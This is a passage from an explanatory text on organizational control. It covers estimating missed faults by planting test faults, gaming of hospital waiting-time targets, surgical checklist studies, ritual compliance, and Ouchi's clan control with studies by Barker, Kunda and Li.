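This turns a list of 30 faults, which could mean either poor work or a thorough review, into an estimate of how many faults the reviewers missed. The estimate is accurate only if planted and real faults are equally easy to find. People who invent faults tend to choose obvious ones, such as a wrong date, while a real fault may lie in an assumption that everyone shares. The table shows how much a difference in difficulty changes the estimate when reviewers have found 30 real faults.

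| Share of real faults that reviewers find | Estimated real faults | Still unfound |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33 | 3 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 |
| 25% | 120 | 90 |

The manager can make planted faults more realistic by copying ones that earlier reviewers missed and people discovered only after something went wrong. The sample will still lack faults that nobody has ever discovered.

Twenty planted faults is also a small sample. If reviewers find 15 of them, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate is about 51% to 91%. That uncertainty alone means the number of real faults could be anywhere from 33 to 59. If the reviewers had found 150 of 200 planted faults, the range for real faults would narrow to about 37 to 44. The manager must also record every planted fault and remove them all afterwards, because any left behind would be real faults.

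### Signs that a proxy has failed

Results that bunch just inside a target are a warning sign that an overseer can test for. For the ambulance services, inspectors used the trend in the number of calls between 7:01 and 8:00 minutes to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00, then compared the prediction with the actual number. In most of the suspicious cases, the actual number fell outside the range that chance would explain. The whole distribution matters too. One service had a spike at every minute, not just the eighth, because staff who entered times by hand had rounded them.

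Bunching just inside a time limit shows that people are responding to the target, but not how. A doctor who hurries to treat a patient before the limit creates the same spike as a clerk who changes the record. To look for false entries, Tenbensel and colleagues took patients with recorded stays of 360 to 369 minutes and checked how many had exactly 360, the last minute inside the limit. If stays were spread evenly over those ten minutes, about 10% would be at 360, and a doctor who hurries has no reason to finish at exactly that minute. The share reached 24% at one hospital whose gaming they rated as only moderate.

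They also found that another hospital recorded 24% of its emergency patients in 2012 as staying less than 15 minutes. Many of these patients had come from their family doctors and gone straight to a short-stay unit. Counting them as emergency patients raised the hospital's score without shortening anyone else's wait. A sudden increase in easy cases is another reason to check which cases are being counted.

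A score that improves much faster than an independent check is often worrying. In 2004–05, official figures showed that English emergency departments saw 96% of patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey reported being seen that quickly. The survey figure had risen from 69% two years earlier, so patients noticed some improvement. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but poor memory alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 19 percentage points.

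A proxy can also fail without dishonesty, because people stop paying attention to cases that no longer affect it. Once a patient has waited four hours, treating them sooner can't improve the four-hour score. In September 2026, NHS England's *Busiest summer ever for NHS but A&Es see record numbers* (2026) announced a record number of emergency patients seen within four hours, a number that can rise simply because more patients arrive. The same month, Wilkinson (2026), in *Investment in EDs has not cut lengthy waiting times as promised*, reported the national auditor's finding that the four-hour figure had gradually improved in recent years, but the share of patients waiting 12 hours or more had tripled since Covid. A shortage of hospital beds could produce the same pattern, so this is not evidence of gaming. But Black (2022), in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher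 mortality*, argues that waits far beyond four hours increase deaths among patients who need admission, so a hospital that tracks only the four-hour figure could miss its most dangerous delays.

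## Controlling by rules and procedures

Managers who have no result to judge and no proxy they trust can still prescribe how people do the work, which Ouchi called behavior control. US food safety rules, which Coglianese and Lazer (2003) describe in *Management-Based Regulation*, show its four steps. Take a factory that cooks chicken:

1. **Specify the procedure.** The factory finds a point where it can control a hazard, such as the oven, and sets a limit, such as a minimum temperature.
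2. **Record compliance.** A worker writes down the temperature at fixed intervals.
3. **Inspect.** Someone else reads the log and watches the oven.
4. **Correct.** If the temperature drops below the limit, the factory keeps the batch off the market, finds the cause and acts to stop it from happening again.

Each step can fail while the others work. The limit may be too low, the worker may fill in the whole log at the end of the shift, or a manager may release the batch anyway. How often to inspect depends on what the inspector needs to see. A refrigerator stays in place after the inspector leaves, so Coglianese and Lazer think occasional visits may be enough to check for one. An inspector may need to be there almost constantly to make sure surfaces are kept clean, because staff might otherwise clean them only during visits.

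### What a rule rests on

Some rules are based on evidence that the prescribed step produces the intended result. For example, many surgeons give patients antibiotics within an hour before the first cut because studies found that this prevents wound infections. A single hospital may perform too few operations to detect this effect in its own figures, but it can rely on studies from elsewhere.

Managers adopt other rules because compliance is all they can check. A company might require two directors to sign every risk assessment, although nobody has studied whether a second signature improves the assessment. It may well help, since a second reader sometimes catches a mistake.

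Rules backed by evidence are hard to distinguish from rules without it in an organization's records, because both produce logs, inspections and compliance rates. An organization can distinguish them by recording the evidence for each rule, with "none yet" as an acceptable entry. This is particularly useful for managers of procedural agencies, who can easily come to value a rule for the protection it gives them.

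### When the overseer knows less than the people doing the work

A regulator may oversee thousands of companies that understand their own work better than it does. Coglianese and Lazer compare three kinds of rule for this situation. A technology rule prescribes equipment or steps, such as a particular filter on a chimney. A performance rule sets a required result, such as a limit on how much of a chemical workers may breathe in, and leaves the method to the company. A management rule requires the company to study its own risks and plan how to control them, and usually also requires it to follow the plan.

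Their advice depends on how much it costs the regulator to measure results, and on whether the companies are similar enough for the same instructions to suit them all:

| | Companies are alike and change slowly | Companies differ or change quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **Results are cheap to measure** | Technology or performance rules | Performance rules |
| **Results are costly to measure** | Technology rules | Management rules |

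The table resembles Ouchi's, but the advice in the last cell is different. Ouchi recommended clan control there because nobody knows which actions work. Coglianese and Lazer assume that the company does know, or can find out more cheaply than the regulator. A juice maker, for example, knows which of its pipes is hard to clean. If the company knows no more than the regulator, as may be the case with AI labs' safety frameworks, its plan can meet every requirement and still not control the risk.

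The company also needs a reason to look for risks. In an example from Coglianese and Lazer, a company has a 10% chance of discovering a way to save $1 million if it studies its processes. The study is worth $100,000 to the company, which will carry it out voluntarily if it costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a problem that the regulator would make the company spend $2 million to fix. The value of the study becomes

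0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000

and the company is better off not looking. A regulator that only makes companies carry out whatever plans they have may therefore discourage planning. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that regulators will usually have to enforce both the planning and the follow-through.

That takes expertise, which inspectors may lack. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant it oversaw, but most did not know enough about bacteria to judge a plant's plan. When the department reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000–01, it found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the plant had not fully analyzed its hazards. The Food and Drug Administration visited fish processors once a year. On about half of those visits, the production line it had chosen to inspect was not running, so the inspector could only read the paperwork.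 Management rules are also meant to draw on what only the company knows, but a company has little reason to put a hazard in its plan if the hazard would be expensive to fix and an inspector is unlikely to notice it.

Even so, after the rules took effect, the department found salmonella in meat and poultry about 10% to 60% less often, depending on the product. But without a comparison group, it is hard to know how much of this decline the rules caused.

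The evidence on toxic chemicals is better. Massachusetts requires companies that use large amounts of these chemicals to plan how to use less, but does not require them to follow the plan. The theory is that many will find savings they want to make. In one survey, about 80% of facilities had carried out at least some of the projects in their plans. The state partly credited its law for an 87% fall in toxic emissions during the 1990s, but many other New England states without a comparable law also did better than the national average.

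Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared just over 31,000 manufacturing plants, some of them in the 14 states that adopted management rules for toxic chemicals in the 1990s. Plants subject to the rules had larger falls in the total weight of toxic chemicals released and were more likely to take steps to reduce pollution at its source. This is good evidence that making companies plan can change what they do, although states that pass such laws may also differ in other ways, and plants report their own releases. The benefit may shrink over time, because a plant's first study is likely to find the cheapest savings and a law that requires only planning gives the plant no reason to make expensive changes later.

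### Testing a procedure on surgical patients

Hospitals can count deaths after surgery, so researchers can test whether a procedure that surgical teams follow does any good. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item safety checklist for operating teams. The team stops to confirm the items aloud before the anesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. They include the patient's identity, the site of the operation, the antibiotics and the count of sponges. Team members also introduce themselves by name and role.

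Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, from the United States to Tanzania. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied the effects of adopting checklists across the province. Ontario's health ministry had announced that hospitals would have to report publicly how often they used a checklist. Both studies compared patients treated before and after a checklist was introduced, without a control group.

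| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Compliance | Teams took all six safety steps that researchers tracked for 34.2% of patients before and 56.7% after | Hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations after June 2010 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
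| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

Chance could explain the falls in Ontario but not those in the eight hospitals. The Ontario study was big enough to detect a large effect. If deaths there had fallen by the same proportion as in the eight hospitals, the rate would have dropped to about 0.38%. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.80 to 1.03, so the checklist may have cut the odds of death by as much as 20%, but it almost certainly did not halve them.

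One explanation is that Ontario's surgical teams did not really use the checklist. Lucian Leape, a patient safety expert at Harvard, thought this was the likely reason, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. The hospitals had reported their own compliance. At a Dutch hospital that Urbach and colleagues cite, teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Patients there died less often when teams completed the checklist, but that comparison is misleading if teams skip items in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway.

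Direct observation makes Leape's explanation more plausible. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared video of 45 gynecological operations in one operating room with the patients' records. According to the records, teams had completed 89% of the checklist items, but the video showed that they had completed only 47%. Most research cannot reveal such a gap because, as *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) points out, few studies describe how teams go through the list.

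Another possibility is that the eight hospitals had more room to improve. Deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% at the four in low- and middle-income countries. They fell from 0.9% to 0.6% at the four in rich countries, which could be chance, and Ontario's death rate was even lower to begin with. But complications also fell at the hospitals in rich countries, from 10.3% to 7.1%, and there was no similar drop in Ontario. Ontario's figures on complications came from administrative records, which can miss changes that a trained observer would notice.

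Some of the improvement in the eight hospitals may also have come from the study itself rather than the checklist. People often work more carefully when they know they are being studied, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Haynes and colleagues found that the improvement did not depend on whether a data collector was in the room, but staff could have known about the study even when no collector was present.

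Results from individual hospitals differ on whether taking the safety steps more often could explain better outcomes. At one hospital, teams already took all six steps for 94.1% of patients, and this share hardly changed, so taking the steps more often cannot explain why complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new team briefings might explain the fall, but the researchers could not measure how often teams held them. At another hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%, which is consistent with earlier research on antibiotics.

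Leape also thought three months was too short for Ontario's hospitals to show a benefit. This argument is less convincing, because Haynes and colleagues began collecting data in the first week of checklist use and, in most of their hospitals, finished within about three months.

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial that introduced the checklist in five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals, one specialty after another in random order, so that those still waiting could serve as a comparison group. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% in operations where the team completed all three parts of the list. Teams did so in only 73% of operations after the checklist was introduced, but across all of those operations complications still fell by 7.5 percentage points. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%,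 which could be chance. The operations after the change included many more orthopedic cases, and five specialties are too few for random ordering to even out such differences, but the fall in complications remained after a statistical adjustment for them.

The checklist therefore probably reduces complications when teams use it properly, but its effect on deaths is uncertain. Requiring hospitals to report that they use it seems to achieve much less.

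A compliance rate is weak evidence of safety until somebody has checked that the record is accurate and that the procedure works. If nobody in Ontario had been able to count deaths or complications, the ministry would have had only the compliance figures, and a rate of 98% would have looked like a success. By contrast, the meat inspectors found violations nearly everywhere they looked closely while contamination was falling.

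### Judging people by how they decide

Some procedures govern how people think through a decision, as when a bank makes its loan officers write down their reasons. Psychologists have compared process accountability, where people expect to justify how they reached a decision, with outcome accountability, where they expect to answer for how it turned out.

In *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates (1996) had people estimate probabilities under each kind of accountability. Those who expected to explain their method were better calibrated, meaning that their estimates were closer to how often the events occurred. Outcome accountability brought no such improvement. This is encouraging for overseers who cannot see results, since they can still ask people to explain their method.

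Later experiments found limits to the benefit. de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, ran three studies in which people had to combine several clues. Process accountability led to better judgments when the task was fairly simple and each clue counted separately, as in estimating the price of a house by adding up the value of its size, location and garden. It had no advantage when the meaning of one clue depended on another, as it does when a doctor considers two drugs that are safe separately but dangerous together.

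Even the benefit in simple tasks may not be reliable. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use*, published in 2017, found that having people justify how they reached a judgment did not change their accuracy or the strategies they used.

These experiments are also hard to apply to work whose results nobody can see. The experimenters knew the right answers, so they could tell whether a way of thinking was good. A manager who does not know the right answers may reward explanations that sound thorough. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, likewise argue that this research stresses the benefits of process accountability but overlooks some issues.

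Controlling people by rules is riskier when conditions change. *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) distinguishes two errors people can then make, sticking too closely to the rules and straying too far from them. An overseer who checks only the process will notice the second error but not the first, because someone who keeps following an outdated rule will appear to be doing the job well.

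### How a procedure turns into a ritual

Ouchi took his idea of purely ceremonial control from John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who explained in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) why organizations keep procedures that may not help their work. Funders, regulators and the public see certain procedures, such as certifying teachers, as signs of a well-run organization. If a procedure gets in the way of daily work, the organization can keep it on paper while staff do something else, a practice Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers then have a reason to avoid close inspection, which might expose the difference.

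Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, pointed out that an organization can also follow a policy faithfully and get nothing from it. They called this means–ends decoupling, as distinct from policy–practice decoupling, in which staff do not follow the policy. The operating teams on video, who skipped about half of the checklist, are an example of the latter. If they had read out every item and their patients had fared no better than without the checklist, that would have been means–ends decoupling.

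Bromley and Powell expected means–ends decoupling to become more common. Closer attention from auditors and evaluators makes it harder for organizations to ignore their own policies, but an auditor can check whether a policy is in use much more easily than whether it works. Ritual compliance develops under the same conditions. A committee might introduce a weekly safety review after an accident, for reasons everyone understands. Five years later, most of the committee's members have left, managers report the attendance rate to the board, and no visible result has indicated whether the review is worth the time.

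An overseer has to know which kind of decoupling is present before trying to fix it. Stricter audits can bring practice closer to policy, but if the policy does not work, they only make people spend more time on it. The dispute over Ontario is largely about which kind occurred there. If Leape is right that teams did not use the checklist, the province needed better training and independent observation. If teams did use it and it made little difference, better enforcement would have been wasted effort. Video of a random sample of operations could have shown whether teams used it.

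### Rules that help people do the work

Many people assume that detailed rules make work worse for those who have to follow them. Paul Adler and Bryan Borys (1996), in *Two Types of Bureaucracy*, replied that this depends on the design of the rules. A coercive rule exists to make reluctant people comply. An enabling rule passes on what earlier workers learned, much as a good recipe helps a cook. Adler and Borys described four features of enabling rules:

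- **Repair:** staff can fix a rule that does not work.
- **Internal transparency:** staff understand the reason for each step.
- **Global transparency:** staff can see how their part fits into the whole process.
- **Flexibility:** staff can depart from the rule when the situation calls for it.

A surgical checklist can be just a reporting requirement, or it can help the team catch errors. In one operating room, a nurse ticks the boxes alone because the hospital has to report a figure. In another, the team knows why each item is there, and a junior nurse can use the pause for the checklist to tell a surgeon that the scan on the screen belongs to another patient.

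Local control alone may not be enough to make a rule enabling. The eight hospitals in the first checklist study all adjusted the checklist to fit their routines. In Ontario, nine hospitals wrote their own versions, but Urbach and colleagues found that results did not vary much with the type of checklist. Hospitals that adopted a checklist early, and so may have been more enthusiastic, did no better than those that waited. Neither comparison tests Adler and Borys's idea closely, since a hospital can write its own checklist and still give its nurses no say in how to use it.

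Enabling rules also depend on people wanting the right result. A contractor who saves money by skipping a test should not be free to decide when the test is unnecessary. Staff can also repair a rule only if they can tell that it has failed. A surgical team soon notices when a checklist lists a scan too late to be useful. But a team reviewing the risk of an accident that has never happened may keep improving its review form for years without learning whether the review prevents anything.

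### Two questions that expose a ritual

A manager who wants to know whether a procedure has become a ritual can first check whether it has ever stopped anything. A useful check should sometimes delay an operation, send back a document or keep a batch of food off the market. In the eight hospitals, about 17% of the patients who should have received antibiotics at the right time still did not after the checklist was introduced. A hospital that does no better and performs 1,000 such operations a year should expect about 170 failures, so if its forms show none, staff are probably filling them in without doing the checks.

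A procedure that has never stopped anything may still be useful. Staff may prepare more carefully because they know the check is coming, or the hazard may be very rare. The manager can test the procedure by planting a fault during a rehearsal, such as a wrong date of birth in a patient file, and seeing whether anyone on the team objects.

The manager should also ask what finding would lead the organization to change the procedure. A good answer includes a specific result and someone who is looking for it. The head of surgery might say the hospital will redesign its checklist if video shows teams skip more than a quarter of the items, or if complications are no lower in the departments that use it. Where nobody can see outcomes, the finding may have to come from faults planted to test the procedure or research elsewhere. If nobody can name a finding that would change the procedure, the organization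 is not treating it as a way to prevent harm, and a board or regulator should give little weight to a perfect record of following it.

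## Controlling by selection, training and shared values

A manager who cannot judge the results of work, and has no rule worth enforcing, can still choose who does the work and influence what they care about. According to Ouchi, an organization can control people either by searching for those who already fit its needs or by hiring those who do not and paying for a system to instruct, monitor and correct them. Searching costs more at first because suitable people are rare and may expect higher pay, but supervision costs more later. Ouchi adds that obvious monitoring tends to offend people's sense of autonomy. They may then do only what the rules demand and need even closer supervision.

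Clan control relies on selection as far as possible and on training for the rest.

### How a clan guides its members

Suppose an intensive care unit wants its nurses to stop any doctor about to insert a central line with unwashed hands. The hospital can make this a rule, but no manager is there at three in the morning, and a nurse who speaks up risks angering a senior colleague.

The unit can start by hiring carefully. The head nurse might ask applicants about a time they challenged someone senior, then ask their former colleagues whether it happened. New nurses spend several months working beside an experienced one, who teaches them when to speak up as well as how to lay out the equipment.

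Ouchi warns that training often makes people identify with the trainer or the group instead of the goal. They behave well because they want to be like someone they respect. They may later come to believe in the goal itself, which he calls internalization. The difference matters when the respected person is wrong. If a head nurse keeps quiet about an infection risk, a nurse who imitates the head nurse will too, but a nurse who cares about preventing infections may speak up.

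Newcomers learn from stories and ceremonies what to do when two values conflict. The unit's staff might retell how a junior nurse once stopped the chief surgeon over a hygiene lapse, and how the surgeon thanked her at the next staff meeting. Newcomers who hear this learn that the unit puts hygiene before deference to senior staff.

Colleagues then do most of the checking. Nurses who share night shifts notice who speaks up and who looks away, and they can allow for circumstances that figures would not record, such as an emergency. They reward colleagues with their approval and lose trust in anyone who keeps looking away.

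### Turnover, growth and drift

People acquire values more slowly than skills, so Ouchi thought that clans need stable membership. Suppose a newcomer takes three years to absorb a unit's values. If the unit stays the same size and loses a random 5% of its staff each year, about 86% (0.95³) of its members will have been there long enough. With 20% turnover the share is 51%, and with 40% it is 22%. Growth also lowers the share. If an organization doubles its staff every year, at most one member in eight will have three years' experience, even if nobody leaves.

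Clans also work poorly when members have different backgrounds, since members may then interpret the same story or hint differently. Selecting similar people reduces these misunderstandings but makes members more likely to overlook the same problems.

Ouchi considered these weaknesses serious enough to make the clan "all but infeasible as a central mechanism of control in modern organizations". Yet he suggested that public agencies, service industries and fast-growing technologies might need it, because their work is hard to measure. A fast-growing technology company may therefore need a clan more than other organizations do and still be the least likely to keep one.

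A clan can also drift far from good practice before anyone corrects it, because its members evaluate each other subtly and slowly. In the intensive care unit, nurses might start leaving lines in for an extra day during a busy winter. If nobody notices any harm, they may continue in spring, and newcomers will learn it as normal. Colleagues' close attention to one another then works against safety, because a nurse who insists on removing lines promptly looks like a difficult colleague.

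### Why a profession is not a clan

Ouchi uses the word "clan" when the shared values belong to one organization, and "profession" when people in many organizations share values through similar training, as doctors and nurses do.

The difference between a profession and a clan matters most when an organization wants its members to do something wrong. Some US hospitals reportedly discouraged clinicians from ordering tests that could reveal infections. A doctor who objects can appeal to standards that the hospital did not write and cannot change. The hospital can dismiss the doctor but cannot revoke the doctor's medical license, which is also valid at other hospitals. A licensing board can also punish a doctor whom the hospital would rather protect. A member of a clan has much less protection, because the people who define good behavior, judge it and punish lapses all work for the same employer.

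Members of a profession may protect one another from complaints, and a whole profession can believe in a treatment that does not work. Professions also take decades to build, so people in a new field may have no agreed training or licensing board to rely on.

In Ouchi's main example of clan control, the corporate research laboratory, much of the control comes from the scientific profession. Universities trained the scientists, and outside journals judge their papers. A company that adopts the laboratory's seminars without these outside ties reproduces only part of that control.

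### Training people who cannot easily leave

Ouchi saw no moral problem when an organization gets shared values purely by selecting people who already hold them, because both sides get what they want. Training people into new values is different, since some may change their beliefs, or appear to, because they need the job. Ouchi thought society accepts this in the Marine Corps, where society puts a more pressing need first. He expected less approval when a company does it in a town with no other employer, or to a middle-aged employee with few other options.

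He considered the danger remote as long as organizations keep an essentially democratic power structure. That only partly reassures most employees, who do not elect their managers. The pressure also makes the control less reliable, because an employee who cannot afford to leave has a strong reason to fake agreement, and managers may not be able to tell this from belief.

### Teams that became stricter than their supervisors

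*Tightening the Iron Cage* (1993), by the communication scholar James Barker, shows how peer control can develop. Barker studied ISE Communications, his pseudonym for a small company that made circuit boards for voice and data equipment. In 1988 ISE replaced its shop-floor supervisors with self-managing teams, which organized their own work and disciplined their own members. Barker observed the teams and interviewed workers as the new system developed.

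At first, team members had to work out what the company's values meant in practice, such as whether commitment to customers required them to stay late to finish an order. ISE then took on many new workers who had not taken part in those discussions. The existing members expected the newcomers to follow what the team had agreed, and began to state it as rules. Over time the teams wrote the rules down and attached penalties to them. One team decided that anyone who came in late a third time and did nothing to correct it would have to leave.

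A worker told Barker that under the old system he could chat with his neighbor when the boss was away, but now his whole team was watching him. Barker called this "concertive control" and concluded that it was stricter than the supervisors' control. It was also harder to resist, because the workers had made the rules themselves and enforced them in the name of values they had accepted.

This sequence fits Ouchi's warning about turnover. The original members' shared understanding did not pass easily to newcomers, so the teams replaced it with rules. The sequence also suggests that peers, like managers, may end up enforcing what is easy to see, such as arriving on time, rather than careful work on a circuit board.

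Barker studied only one company, so the study cannot show how often teams become this strict. The comparison with the old system also depended partly on what workers remembered of it. ISE could count and test the boards it shipped, so its teams would probably have found out if their rules were ruining the product, whereas a team whose results nobody can see would not.

### Building a culture on purpose

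At ISE, the workers turned the company's values into rules, whereas Gideon Kunda studied managers who set out to design a culture themselves. His book *Engineering Culture* (1992) is an ethnography of a large, successful technology company he called Tech. Popular management writers admired the company for having moved beyond bureaucracy. According to its publisher, Temple University Press, the book draws on observation, in-depth interviews and a wide variety of company documents.

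Tech's managers promoted an informal workplace that rewarded initiative and creativity. They spread its values through speeches, training workshops, newsletters and slogans such as "do what's right". Kunda called this normative control, an attempt to direct people's work by shaping the thoughts and feelings behind it. If it succeeds, employees work hard because they identify with the company and enjoy the work, and managers need orders and bonuses less.

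Kunda found that many employees took part in the culture with some distance. They could explain it fluently and joke about it, sometimes in the same conversation. Some found it hard to tell which of their feelings about the company were their own. Engineers also talked a lot about burnout. *Engineered Culture and Normative Control*, an episode of the Talking About Organizations podcast about the book, describes the irony that Tech praised autonomy but rewarded a form of it that got the most work out of people and did great harm to their lives.

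Attendance at workshops and fluent use of company slogans give an overseer only weak evidence of shared values. Kunda needed long observation and private conversations to tell whether employees believed in the company's values or were only acting as if they did, and a board that visits for a day will mostly see the outward behavior.

Kunda did not test whether the culture made Tech's products better. Good engineers or a growing market could have made Tech successful and also provided the money for the workshops. The study also covered only one company in one period, and another ethnographer might have interpreted the jokes differently. The book is better evidence of how employees experienced an engineered culture than of what the company gained from it.

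### Adding shared values to the agency model

Agency theory usually assumes that agents care only about their own pay and effort. Li's (2020) Temple University dissertation, *Information Asymmetry Between Principal and Agent in Some Performance Evaluation Models*, adds agents who partly share the principal's goal. The principal can pay a bonus for measured results or for measured effort, or train an agent to care about the result and pay a wage without a bonus.

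The model resembles the earlier one for bonus rates. In a simple version, it works as follows:

1. **The result** is *e* + noise, where *e* is effort and the noise has variance σ².
2. **Effort** costs the agent *e*²/2 − *ue*. The number *u* shows how agreeable the task turns out to be, and the agent learns it only after taking the job. It averages zero and has variance *s*, which represents uncertainty about the task.
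3. **Training** makes the agent value each unit of the result at λ. This costs the principal *m*λ², so each further bit of commitment is more expensive than the last.
4. **The agent chooses** *e* = λ + *u*. An untrained agent who receives a bonus rate *b* for results would choose *b* + *u*.

Commitment therefore motivates the agent just as a bonus would, but the principal pays for it through training. If the agent's dislike of risk is *r*, the principal's best expected gain from each option is

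Clan control: 1 / [2(2*m* − 1 + *r*σ²)] + *s*/2

Pay for results: 1 / [2(1 + *rs*/(1 + *rs*) + *r*σ²)] + ln(1 + *rs*)/(2*r*)

The formula for paying for effort is the second formula with σ² replaced by the variance of the noise in measured effort. The table uses *r* = 1, *m* = 2 and a value of 1 for this variance.

| Noise in results (σ²) | Uncertainty about the task (*s*) | Pay for results | Pay for effort | Clan control | Ouchi's advice |
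|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.17 | Output or behavior control |
| 10 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.04 | Behavior control |
| 0 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 1.17 | Output control |
| 10 | 2 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 1.04 | Clan control |

The model's results match Ouchi's except in the third row, where the principal can measure results perfectly but the task is uncertain. Ouchi would measure the results, as the fashion boutique does with its buyers. Li finds that clan control is better, giving university research as an example. A university can count publications, but it usually pays researchers a salary and looks for people who already want to do research. The example is not clear-cut, because Li also says that universities reward faculty for the number of papers they publish in top journals.

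The cost of training also matters. If *m* is below 1, clan control beats paying for results, however certain the task is. Even then, the principal rarely wants complete commitment. With *m* = 2 and no noise in the results, the best λ is one-third. With a noise variance of 10, it falls to one-thirteenth, because an agent who cares about the result suffers from its uncertainty and needs higher pay to accept it.

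The clan's advantage in the last two rows depends on Li's generous assumption that clan members reveal how agreeable the task turned out to be, at no extra cost, so the principal can adjust the wage to match. If they kept this to themselves, the clan's value would fall from 1.17 to 0.69 in the third row and from 1.04 to 0.59 in the fourth, and the clan would no longer be the best choice anywhere in the table. A clan whose members hide bad news from their managers may therefore have lost much of its value, however committed they are.

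The principal in the model also knows exactly how committed each agent is, whereas Tech's managers could not easily tell real belief from an act. The agent always knows how much effort is best once the work begins. The model therefore describes work that specialists understand and their managers do not, but not a research problem that nobody knows how to solve.

### What the correlations show

In Sihag and Rijsdijk's meta-analysis, clan control had the highest average correlation with performance, at 0.32, but results varied widely across the 58 samples that measured it. Sihag and Rijsdijk estimate that the true correlation lies between −0.14 and 0.68 in 95% of settings, so more clan control may go with worse performance in some organizations.

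Part of the advantage may come from how researchers measured clan control and performance. Of the 58 samples, 53 used people's own ratings of performance, although the average was not significantly lower in the five that used records. Clan control was most strongly associated with satisfaction, commitment and good relationships, which overlap with the sense of community that some studies used to measure clan control.

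Sihag and Rijsdijk based their conclusion that the three kinds of control strengthen one another on a short calculation. When they considered all three together, the direct effect of output control on performance was 0.10. They then added the indirect effects through the other two. Output control had a correlation of 0.53 with behavior control, whose direct effect was 0.10, and of 0.37 with clan control, whose direct effect was 0.22:

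0.10 + (0.53 × 0.10) + (0.37 × 0.22) ≈ 0.23

They inferred that the other controls strengthen output control because its total effect (0.23) is larger than its direct effect (0.10). But a total calculated this way roughly equals the original correlation between output control and performance, which was 0.24. It will exceed the direct effect whenever organizations that use one control also tend to use the others, and the others improve performance.

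Few of the studies had checked directly whether output control has a larger effect where clan control is also strong.

### A direct test of combined controls

Liu, Yetton and Sauer (2010), in *Organizational control and project performance*, tested combinations of controls. They surveyed senior managers at Australian construction and information technology companies and analyzed 90 responses. The managers described their controls and rated how well their projects met expectations for cost, time and quality. The survey measured "input control", which covered selecting, training and developing project managers, instead of clan control. It therefore measured how a clan chooses and prepares its members, but not whether they share values.

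The researchers treated construction as the more predictable kind of work. The table shows how strongly each control was related to performance, with zero meaning no relationship.

| Control | Construction (54 responses) | Information technology (36 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Output control | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Behavior control | 0.32 | 0.14 (could be chance) |
| Selection and training | 0.31 | 0.42 |

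Behavior control seemed to matter less in the less predictable industry, as Ouchi's table suggests, but output control was about equally useful in both. Liu and colleagues explain that a demanding target can motivate people to look for a better method when nobody can prescribe one. This works only if the target measures something worth having. A software client can tell whether a project was late, but a target for preventing rare accidents may only encourage people to improve their paperwork.

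In construction, output control seemed to work better alongside strong behavior control, although the evidence was borderline. But stronger output control weakened the benefit of selection and training. The effect of selection and training was about 0.24 when output control was average, about 0.52 when it was one standard deviation weaker, and close to zero (0.24 − 0.28 = −0.04) when it was one standard deviation stronger. Liu and colleagues had predicted this weakening from research suggesting that deadlines and negative feedback can make people enjoy their work less for its own sake.

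They found no significant conflict between the two in information technology and concluded that the effects add up. That conclusion is weak, because the estimate (−0.16) had the same sign as the one in construction, and 36 responses are too few to rule out an equally large effect. The two industries also differ in more ways than predictability, and the managers rated their own companies' projects.

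Liu and colleagues describe a case that supports using several controls together. Cardinal, Sitkin and Long followed a start-up moving company that at one stage relied on behavior control and cut back on output control, selection and training. Its performance dropped sharply, then recovered when it brought the other controls back. The case is only suggestive, because a young company's performance can rise and fall for many reasons.

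On the combined evidence of these studies, a manager who relies on committed people can probably add checks on how they work, but should be careful about adding strong targets. That evidence does not justify the general advice to use more of every control. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, targets draw effort away from whatever they leave out, which is another reason to be careful with them.

### Evidence from the wrong kind of work

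These studies all needed some measure of performance. They therefore say least about work that has none, which is where Ouchi recommended clans.

The effect could be larger in work that cannot be measured, because people have nothing else to guide them. It could also be smaller or negative, because a team with a strong culture and a bad approach can continue for years if it cannot see its results. A sales team with the same problem will see its sales fall and may change course. Sihag and Rijsdijk could not test which is right, and recommend that future studies examine whether the ability to measure outcomes changes how well each control works.

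Researchers could get better evidence on whether these controls work by planting the same 20 faults in the documents of 40 safety review teams and comparing how many faults the teams with strong and weak shared values find. They could also study work whose results eventually became known, such as research projects from 30 years ago, using records of how the laboratories hired and judged people at the time. The records must have been written before the results were known, because people tend to remember successful laboratories as having had a good culture.

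### Signs that a clan is failing

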